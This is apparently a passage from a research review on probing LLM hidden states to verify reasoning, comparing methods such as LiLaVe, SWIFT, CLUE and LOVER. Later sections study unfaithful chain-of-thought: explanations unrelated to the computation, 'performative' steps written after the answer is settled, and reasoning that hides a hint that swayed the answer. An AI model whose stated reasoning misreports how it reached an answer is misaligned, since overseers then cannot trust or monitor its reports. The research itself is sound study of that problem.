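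The table compares LiLaVe with two 8-billion-parameter text verifiers by their AUROC in judging solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. Each text verifier was trained on more than 250,000 examples, one with solutions by a Mistral model and the other with solutions by a DeepSeek model. "Token probabilities" is a simple confidence score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the last few tokens it wrote.

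| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Text verifier (Mistral data) | Text verifier (DeepSeek data) | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

LiLaVe performs about as well as the text verifiers with a small fraction of the compute. However, it had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on solutions from the same generator and mostly on the same kinds of question. Its results on other kinds of question are uneven. A LiLaVe trained on GSM8K reached 0.84 on MATH, while one trained on MATH reached only 0.53 on linear equations.

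LiLaVe got a strong signal from Llama 3.1 8B without any reasoning training, which complicates a suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that reasoning training strengthens the signal. They found a much weaker signal in an ordinary Llama model than in a reasoning model built on the same base. However, they had only one solution per question from the ordinary model, which may have given their probe too little to learn from.

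Despite LiLaVe's good AUROC, choosing its highest-scoring solution became less accurate than a plain majority vote as the number of samples rose towards 16. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that more samples bring more wrong answers that the verifier scores highly, as Cobbe and colleagues had found with text-based verifiers. Weighting each vote by its LiLaVe score worked best on all four datasets, though its advantage over plain voting was small on two.

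### SWIFT: a learned weight for each token

LiLaVe ignores everything before the last 16 tokens and counts those 16 equally. SWIFT, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced, uses every token and learns how much each should count. It joins the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$ and computes two numbers from it, a reward $r_t$ and a raw weight $\tilde{g}_t$:

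$$\begin{pmatrix} \tilde{g}_t \\ r_t \end{pmatrix} = W h_t + b, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\tilde{g}_t), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, r_t}{\max\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

SWIFT learns only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The solution's score $R$ is the weighted average of the token rewards, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a solution had three tokens, with rewards of 2, −3 and 1 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The score would be (1.8 − 0.3 + 0.5) / 1.5, or about 1.33, which corresponds to a 79% probability of being right. The second token's bad reward has little effect because its weight is low. SWIFT learns these weights from outcome labels alone, without labels for individual tokens. In examples, the tokens with the most influence included numbers, mathematical symbols, the word "answer" and the marker that ends the response.

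For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, while the text reward models it was compared with have roughly 7 to 13 billion. It was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions each. Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.2% of MATH problems with one sample. When SWIFT chose among 64 samples, its choice was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the best text reward model.

The fairest comparison is with a text model trained on the same solutions, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one. Averaged over three generators and three sample sizes, SWIFT scored 57.5% on MATH and the text model scored 51.1%. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, at 89.0% to 88.4%. The main tables leave out majority voting, which had beaten the single answer LiLaVe selected.

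### CLUE: distance from past successes and failures

SWIFT and LiLaVe both fit a classifier to labelled examples. CLUE, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, only takes averages. It records the hidden states in every layer just before the reasoning starts and just after it ends, then subtracts the first set from the second:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

The subtraction should remove some of the question's influence and leave the change during reasoning. CLUE averages $\Delta h$ over 10,000 correct solutions to get a "success" centre, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a "failure" centre. For a new solution, it measures the distance to each centre in every layer, averages these distances across layers, and predicts that the solution is correct if the success centre is closer. Liang and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no gradient training,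 but it uses 20,000 labels, four times as many as LiLaVe needed for a dataset.

They compared CLUE with GPT-4o, which judged the same competition problems from the text after the reasoning block. Their acceptance and rejection rates give these values of J:

| Generator | Test | J, CLUE | J, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
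| Polaris, 4B | AIME 2024 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Polaris, 4B | AIME 2025 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

CLUE was far better than GPT-4o at judging solutions from the weaker generator. On solutions from the stronger generator, it lost one comparison despite slightly higher plain accuracy (81.1% against 80.1%). Its plain accuracy was higher because most of those solutions were correct and CLUE accepted more solutions, both correct and incorrect. GPT-4o did worse in every case when it was shown the full reasoning. It dates from 2024, so a current judge would be harder to beat.

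CLUE can also rank solutions by their distance from the success centre. With 64 samples from the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, a majority vote among the 16 closest solutions got 21 problems right (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64. The 2026 conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, adds tests in other domains and reports gains there too.

### LOVER: logic in place of labels

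LOVER, the method from *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* that attaches a true and a false statement to each solution, has no labels at all. It trains a small network on hidden states from the middle layer and requires its scores to be logically compatible. Let $p_i^+$ be the probability it gives to "This is a true answer" after solution $i$, and $p_i^-$ the probability it gives to "This is a false answer". The first requirement is

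$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \sum_i \left[(p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right]$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second prevents the network from satisfying this by outputting 0.5 for everything. LOVER also requires solutions with the same final answer to get the same score and exactly one of the different answers to be true.

These rules don't use the correct answer, so a network that confidently chose the same wrong answer every time would satisfy them perfectly. They also keep LOVER from measuring the quality of reasoning. In the pen problem, responses (a) and (d) both answer 8, so training pushes them towards the same score even though (d)'s reasoning leads to 24. The last rule also assumes that at least one sample is right, which is false for questions the model can't solve.

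LOVER still works fairly well. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it chose the right answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for majority voting and 83.2% for the same network trained with labels. Across the main tests, it beat majority voting by an average of 3.3 points. For these results, LOVER added up the scores of all the solutions that shared an answer, so popular answers still had an advantage. When it used only the single highest score, it got 70.6% on the GSM8K test. The comparison did not include a text-based verifier.

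### Difficulty can look like correctness

The AUROCs above mix solutions to many questions, and a verifier can do well on such a mixture without assessing any reasoning. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in nine of ten attempts and a hard question right in one of ten. A verifier that gives every attempt at the easy question the same high score, and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. But it can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong attempt at the same question.

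Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the measure into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is about 0.99. Many probe experiments use only one solution per question, so $\lambda$ is 0 and their results don't show whether the probe can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same question.

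A verifier can appear to read correctness when it is only detecting question difficulty. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a measure of question difficulty predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the solution being scored. Bulut also reconstructed a published type of probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of the reasoning. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across all questions but 0.496, about chance, when comparing solutions to the same question.

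Hidden states contain information about difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict it and found that they still tracked difficulty after accounting for the prompt's length, its topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. Nothing about training on outcome labels prevents a probe from using that information, or other clues such as length and confidence.

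Some of the signal in hidden states reflects whether the individual solution is correct, not just how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run their layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a difficulty baseline across questions, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Best-of-N results also provide evidence of this signal. All the candidates answer the same question, so its difficulty can't help a verifier choose among them and can't explain SWIFT's 15-point gain on MATH.

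Verifiers that read hidden states probably rely partly on the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues also trained SWIFT on logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, instead of hidden states. Averaged over the MATH tests, accuracy was 45.7% with one sample, 52.8% with the logit version and 57.5% with the hidden-state version, so logits alone give about 60% of the gain. But confidence can't be the whole explanation. On the linear equations, Piotrowski and colleagues found that Llama was often more confident in the last few tokens of its wrong answers than in those of its right ones, and LiLaVe still reached 0.93.

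In one test, Llama processed solutions written by a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. On MATH-500, a probe on Llama's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.91 for these solutions, compared with 0.93 for a probe on Phi's own hidden states. Much of what the probe uses must therefore be recoverable from the question and the written solution, without access to the internal states of the model that produced the answer.

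### Hidden errors that a probe can predict but not repair

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go further, concluding that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the text. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last-token hidden states of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. On 200 new problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95. Asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87.

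A probe using only the hidden state from the first reasoning step reached 0.79, while a classifier using word counts from that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap of 0.20 as information that is not visible in the text. However, they measured it on only one model, and word counts are a weak baseline. The hidden state also reflects the whole question, including its difficulty, while the classifier uses only the words of the first step, so difficulty alone could produce much of the gap.

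A predictive signal appeared in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but its strength varied widely. In cross-validation on the 100 training problems, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 for the 72B version. Results on new problems are available for five of the nine models. For the smallest model, AUROC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems.

The team also checked the effect of problem difficulty by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For four models, the average scores differed by 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these gaps imply within-problem AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was reversed, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.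 The headline 0.95 therefore seems to come mostly from differences between problems.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of the 3B and 7B models, in four ways:

- *Steering.* They subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. The strongest setting raised the 7B model's accuracy by 4 points and lowered the 3B model's by 6.
- *Selection.* They sampled 12 solutions and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right 88% of the time.
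- *Self-correction.* Asking the model to revise every solution cost 3 points. Even asking it to revise only the solutions that really were wrong gained just 1.
- *Patching.* They copied hidden states from a right solution into the generation of a wrong one. Blending the two equally reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it can detect errors but not fix them. The experiments support a narrower claim. Selection doesn't change the reasoning, so its failure shows only that the probe is poor at comparing solutions to the same problem. That is expected from the within-problem figures, and the probe had little chance to learn the comparison because it was trained on one solution per problem. SWIFT, which was trained on eight solutions per question, selected much better. In the patching test, the blended states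 may simply have disrupted the model. One variant, which only subtracted the error direction, raised the 7B model from 33% to 47% on the few problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions.

So using the signal in these four ways did not reliably improve reasoning. It is unclear whether the model itself uses the signal, since a probe can find information that the model never acts on. The team also did not try training a model with the probe's score as its reward.

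### Can a probe find the step where the reasoning fails?

A verifier of reasoning should ideally be able to identify the faulty step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each solution after successive steps and had the model finish it several times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates $V_t$, the chance of success after step $t$. The best chance still ahead in the solution is

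$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and the failing step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Taking the maximum over later steps means that an error doesn't count if the model recovers from it.

Their main probe, trained on outcome labels, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven simple text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Compared with this stronger text baseline, the advantage of hidden states shrinks to 0.03 or 0.04. After the researchers removed the influence of five variables, including length and difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72.

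With the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the wrong solutions that had a failing step partway through as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions from which the model could still have recovered at any point. This may be because a model that makes a sign error and then works it through neatly ends up in much the same state as one that has finished correctly. A different probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the hidden states contain information that could separate them.

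Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to predict the position of the failing step directly. They compared it with a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. For the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups. For the 8B model, the only probe tested did clearly worse than the rule.

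These results don't rule out a better probe. The researchers labelled the failing steps using only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some labels are probably wrong. In about half the solutions, the hidden state saved for the final step came from an earlier step.

Outcome labels are a poor measure of whether an individual step is correct, because training copies the final label to every step. A probe trained on these labels can at best estimate the chance of eventual success from the hidden states so far.

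*Outcome Is Not Verification* isolates the effect of the labels by training two linear scorers on the same steps and the same hidden states from Qwen3-4B. One is trained to predict whether the final answer is right, and the other whether the step is valid. The steps come from artificial problems in arithmetic and logic. Each problem has two versions that differ in one input, so the same written step, such as "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10", can be valid in one and invalid in the other. Some errors affect the final answer, while others fall in a side calculation that doesn't affect it.

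| Test | Arithmetic, outcome labels | Arithmetic, step labels | Logic, outcome labels | Logic, step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the valid copy of a step above the invalid copy | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Separates valid from invalid steps when the outcome is the same (AUROC) | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| Finds the first invalid step | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.831 | 0.961 |

The outcome-trained scorer did well on the first test, probably because an invalid step often led to a wrong answer in these problems. The second test removes this advantage by comparing steps only among solutions with the same outcome. In logic, a scorer trained on step labels did far better on the second test than the outcome-trained one, so the hidden states contained information about step validity that training on outcome labels had not extracted.

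The gain was small in arithmetic, and step labels made the scorer worse at finding the first invalid step. When the steps used a style of wording absent from training, the step-trained scorer's success rate fell to 0.438, compared with 0.671 for the outcome-trained scorer. This test needs a fixed cutoff between valid and invalid, and a cutoff chosen on familiar wording may not suit new wording. Step labels are also much harder to get outside artificial problems like these, where a program can check every line.

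## How can the internal representation of the reasoning be compared with the answer?

Several newer methods try to compare the answer with the reasoning inside the model, which a probe that only predicts correctness doesn't do. Such a comparison could establish three different things. Suppose a model solving the pen problem works out that 12 pens make 4 groups and answers 8. The information is present if a classifier can recover the 4 from the hidden states, and the model uses it if changing it inside the model changes the answer. The third thing to establish is whether the written reasoning reports the 4 groups, since a model can hold and use information that it never writes down.

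### Training the explanation to predict the verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, built the comparison into training. Each of their training sequences contains a problem, a written explanation and a short claim, such as whether a proof is valid. An outside program, such as a proof checker, supplies the correct label for the claim. A small added classifier, the consistency head, must predict that label from the hidden states over the explanation. It averages the states $h_i$ over the explanation's tokens $S$ and applies a single linear layer:

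$$z = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $L_{\text{claim}}$ penalises wrong claims, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises wrong predictions by the head. Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one added loss. The consistency loss adjusts the model as well as the head, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. Training therefore reshapes the hidden states to make the label easy to read from them.

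One experiment used Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. Ananthula and Kumarappan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 examples, each with a theorem, a candidate proof, an explanation and Lean's verdict. About half the proofs contained a deliberate error, such as citing a rule about multiplication to prove a statement about addition. The head correctly predicted Lean's verdict on all 200 test examples. In two versions of the model trained without the consistency loss, it was correct on 49% and 51% of them.

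That gap probably overstates the effect. The two baselines set $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ to zero, and the paper describes no other training for the head, so their scores may only reflect guessing by an untrained classifier. A fairer baseline would freeze the ordinary model and train the same linear layer on its hidden states. The task was also easy because the explanations came from small pools of stock sentences, each matched to one verdict, so a sentence such as "The proof mentions hr, which is not bound in the theorem" reveals the label.

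To test what the head had learned, the researchers paired valid proofs with explanations of failure, and broken proofs with explanations of success. The head's prediction matched the explanation in every case and matched Lean's verdict on the proof in 1%. A head trained on the hidden states over the proof instead showed the reverse pattern. The explanation head therefore detects whether the explanation describes success or failure. Used as a verifier, it would approve a broken proof that came with a confident explanation, much as a text-based consistency judge approves the 24-pound answer.

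The model also did not reliably use the information that the head could extract. In the version whose head scored 100% from the explanation, the model's own written verdict was right only 64% of the time.

The result in the game of Go has a similar weakness. The head had to predict which of ten win-probability bands a position fell into from the hidden states over a written commentary. It scored 81.1% with the consistency loss and 25.1% without it. But according to an appendix, the commentary came from templates that used the Go engine's own win probability, which would put part of the answer in the text.

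### Testing use by patching

Ananthula and Kumarappan tested whether the information affects the claim by patching hidden states from one run of a model into another run. They used a tiny two-layer model and artificial sentences, each describing one of eight categories.

1. They ran the model on a sequence about category A and saved the hidden states over the explanation after the first layer.
2. They ran it on a sequence about category B and replaced the hidden states over that explanation with the saved ones.
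3. They let the second layer finish and checked which category the model claimed.

The patch changed the claim to A in 73% to 89% of 64 pairs for models trained with the consistency loss, depending on which tokens the head had averaged, and in 31% for models trained without the loss. Patching after the second layer never changed the claim, as expected, because no later layer remained to carry the change forward.

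This is good evidence that the small model used its explanation, and that the loss made it rely on the explanation more. The result did not clearly carry over to GPT-2. In the Lean experiment, patching shifted the head's raw score by 11.6, compared with 0.2 or less in the models without the loss. But it shifted the model's own written verdict by 5.3, which is between the shifts of 6.1 and 3.7 in the two baselines.

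### Correct claims beside unrelated explanations

The experiment on computer code shows the clearest difference between the hidden states and the text. The model received a short program, wrote an explanation and made 12 structured claims about properties such as running time and memory use. The head's average accuracy on the 12 claims was 98.6% with the consistency loss and 28.6% without it.

But the explanations described other programs. Given selection sort, the model correctly answered that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." It explained a Caesar cipher, which encodes text by shifting letters, as a search for palindromes. Only about 18% of the explanations the team reviewed gave the right running time, while guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

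A head can be near-perfect even when the explanation is unrelated, because each hidden state can draw on every earlier token. The average of the hidden states over the explanation can therefore contain facts about the program that are missing from the explanation itself.

Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so it learned to write explanations unrelated to its programs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model with ordinary training would do this. It does show that the consistency loss failed to correct the mismatch. Raising $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, and a pretrained GPT-2 did no better than one trained from scratch.

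They conclude that a loss on hidden states has no influence on the text. That seems too strong, since the head and the text share the same hidden states. The more likely reasons for the lack of effect are that the consistency loss fell almost to zero within the first pass through the data, and that the head was trained only on explanations from the dataset, never on ones the model had written.

### The same head with different tokens

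FEVER is a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence, and the task is to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. On this task, the researchers varied which hidden states the head averaged. With a four-layer model trained from scratch, the head scored 99.0% when it averaged the states for both the evidence and the claim, and 44.0% when it averaged only those for the evidence.

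Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the contrast to shortcuts in the claims, whose wording is often a clue to the label. They see the lower-scoring head as the better test of whether the model uses the evidence. Their swap test complicates this interpretation. It kept the claim fixed, replaced the evidence, and checked whether the head's prediction matched the label for the new evidence.

| States the head averaged | From scratch: accuracy (%) | From scratch: matches new evidence (%) | Pretrained GPT-2: accuracy (%) | Pretrained GPT-2: matches new evidence (%) |
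|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and claim | 99.0 | 98.2 | 83.6 | 34.4 |
| Evidence only | 44.0 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 45.8 |

The pretrained results fit the shortcut explanation, because the head that covered the claim often kept its old prediction when the evidence changed. The results from scratch don't fit it, because a head that relied on the claim's wording couldn't have changed its prediction 98% of the time while the claim stayed the same. It is also odd that a small model trained from scratch beat a pretrained one by 15 points at judging real sentences, so the 99% deserves some caution.

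The 44% may have a simpler explanation. These models process text from left to right, and the evidence comes before the claim, so the head has to predict whether the evidence supports the claim from hidden states that contain no information about the claim. We would expect a low score whether or not the model later uses the evidence properly.

### Comparing samples that share an answer

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, need no extra training. Their method samples several responses to a question, groups them by final answer, and favours a group whose members have similar activations. The idea is that if responses reach the same answer from very different internal states, the reasons behind the answer may be incoherent. Each answer $a$ gets the score

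$$V_a = \lambda\, C_a + (1-\lambda)\, F_a$$

where $F_a$ is the share of all responses that gave the answer and $C_a$ is the average cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of responses in the group. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The activations come from one layer, often near the middle of the model, at the point just before the model writes its answer.

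Suppose five responses to the pen problem give 24 three times and 8 twice. The three pairs of responses that give 24 have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5, and the single pair that gives 8 has a similarity of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer 24 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, and the answer 8 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The method therefore picks 8, even though the majority gave 24. For any $\lambda$ below one third, it would pick 24. At $\lambda = 1$ the vote no longer counts, and an answer that appeared only once would always win, because there is no second response with that answer to lower its similarity score.

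Jiang and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, sampling 6 or 12 responses to each. Average accuracy was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points above majority voting, depending on the model, and the best single setting gained 4.0 points. These figures cover only questions where the responses disagreed, so the gain over a whole benchmark would be smaller. The team also used half the labelled data to choose $\lambda$ and the layer. A version that used a separate text model to compare the written responses gained 0.6 to 1.1 points, so the activations added less than a point over the text alone.

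A variant of the method first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a small number of active features. To test whether similar activations go with coherent reasoning, the team took questions on which 12 responses split almost evenly between two answers and had DeepSeek-R1 judge which group's reasoning was more coherent. The sparse variant's choice matched DeepSeek-R1's 82% to 99% of the time. The choice based on raw activations matched only 45% to 73% of the time, yet that version improved accuracy by about as much, so the accuracy gains don't seem to come from coherence as DeepSeek-R1 judged it.

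The method also never compares a response's reasoning with that response's own answer. If several responses calculated 24 and then wrote 8, their activations could be very similar, and the group would then score well. The same could happen if the responses all misread the price. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a systematically wrong model may have consistent activations. A high score shows that the responses reached their answer in similar internal states, but not what those states contain or whether the text reports it.

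### Looking for the explanation's concept in the hidden states

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares the content of an explanation with the content of the model's hidden states. The main test uses questions that require two linked facts. For example, when asked for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, the model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. After the model answers and explains its answer, the method checks the explanation in three steps.

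1. Another language model extracts the linking concept from the explanation, which here should be Ingmar Bergman.
2. A tool called Patchscopes translates hidden states into words. It inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. The method applies it across layers at the last token of the film's name, where earlier research had located the linking concept.
3. If the extracted concept appears in any of the descriptions, the method counts the explanation as faithful.

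| Model | Accuracy (%) | Explanation's concept found, right answers (%) | Explanation's concept found, wrong answers (%) | Correct concept found, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 7.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 16.6 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 22.3 | 68.8 | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 21.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 52.9 |

Even when the final answer was right, the tool found the correct linking concept in the hidden states only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, going straight from *Persona* to Sweden without identifying the director. In that case, an explanation that names Bergman would be correct but unfaithful. But the tool may also have missed a concept that was there, and the method can't distinguish these two possibilities.

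A wrong explanation can still be faithful, as with the misread pen price. An explanation that names the wrong director counts as faithful if the same name appears in the hidden states. More than half of the Gemma models' explanations for wrong answers counted as faithful.

Finding Bergman in the hidden states shows that the model represents a concept its text mentions, but not that it used the concept to reach Sweden. For text classification, the researchers therefore tested the effect of removing a concept instead of looking for it. They estimated a direction for each concept by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They then removed that direction while the model classified a text and measured how much the probability of its chosen label changed. Between 53% and 96% of the concepts named in explanations of right answers affected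 the label, depending on the model and dataset. The share was higher for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than for the 27-billion one on both datasets.

Bhan and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise unfaithful explanations. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 61% to 75%. Adding the probe's "faithful" direction to the hidden states turned 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations into faithful ones.

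In all these tests, the model answered before it explained, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. A chain of thought, however, comes before the answer and can contribute to it.

### When does the model settle on an answer?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare the hidden states with the text one step at a time. After each step $t$, they pass the hidden state through the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens, and read off the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer's token. If $p_t$ exceeds 0.3, the method treats the model as committed. Separately, $c_t$ is 1 if the correct answer has appeared in the text so far and 0 otherwise. The agreement over $T$ steps is

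$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose a five-step solution to the pen problem gives 8 a probability of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the text first states the total in step 5. The two measures match only at steps 1 and 5, so the agreement is 40%.

Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on a test of broad knowledge. The method also sorts the mismatches into overlapping types. Of the 168,302 detections, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, which they interpret as text the model writes after it has reached an answer.

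The definition doesn't require that, however. A step counts as confabulated if the two measures disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, even if that probability is low. For example, the steps after the text states the right answer qualify if the logit lens keeps giving that answer a probability near zero. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses that didn't meet the paper's criterion for early commitment. In a closer look at 1,704 of the steps, the average probability was 0.85, which suggests commitment, but that sample is under 2% of the total.

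The logit lens may also track the word that is about to appear instead of the solution. In one example, the model used an inequality to show that an expression is at least 16. The probability of the answer stayed at zero during that step and jumped to 1 only in the next, when the model wrote that the minimum is 16. The method also checks only for the correct answer. If a model settles on 24 pounds for the pens and never mentions the correct answer, 8, both measures stay at zero and the agreement is 100%, even though the method hasn't compared the reasoning with the answer the model gave.

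Interventions provide better evidence about whether the later steps matter. Li and colleagues cut responses off at a confabulated step and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same responses at a random step. That comparison is partly circular, because they chose the confabulated step where the right answer was most probable. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points. It reached about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles and was close to zero on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

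In another test, they replaced one step with text from an unrelated response and kept the rest of the response. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps, so the model seems to make little use of confabulated steps on average. On one logic benchmark, though, replacing them lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

They also removed the direction associated with the answer's token from the hidden states. In the most extreme case, 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. The strongest settings reduced the output to repeated fragments of the answer word, so some of these switches may have happened because the model was damaged, not because it lost its commitment to the answer.

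Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, avoid one of these problems by predicting the answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and compared three ways of finding the answer partway through the reasoning:

- a probe on the hidden states so far
- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and has the model answer at once
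- a second language model that reads the text so far and reports whether it has settled on an answer

Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, probably because no single token reliably holds the answer throughout a long reasoning chain. The probe that worked learns a weight for each token, as SWIFT does.

On MMLU, a broad test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and forced answering could predict the final answer from the beginning, well before the text reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so about half of the gap remained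 on the harder questions.

The probe shows that the answer is present early, and forced answering shows that the model can give it without the remaining steps. So on easy questions, much of the chain isn't needed for the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Small models seem to need the steps more. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

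Some of the text reflects internal changes. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, but the evidence that they happen at the same step as those shifts is inconsistent.

### Detecting an unmentioned hint

Another way to compare the reasoning with the answer is to add a possible influence on the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They labelled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. They kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Because the labels are based on the answers to both versions of each question,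 they show whether the hint changed the answer, which can't be determined by reading a single response.

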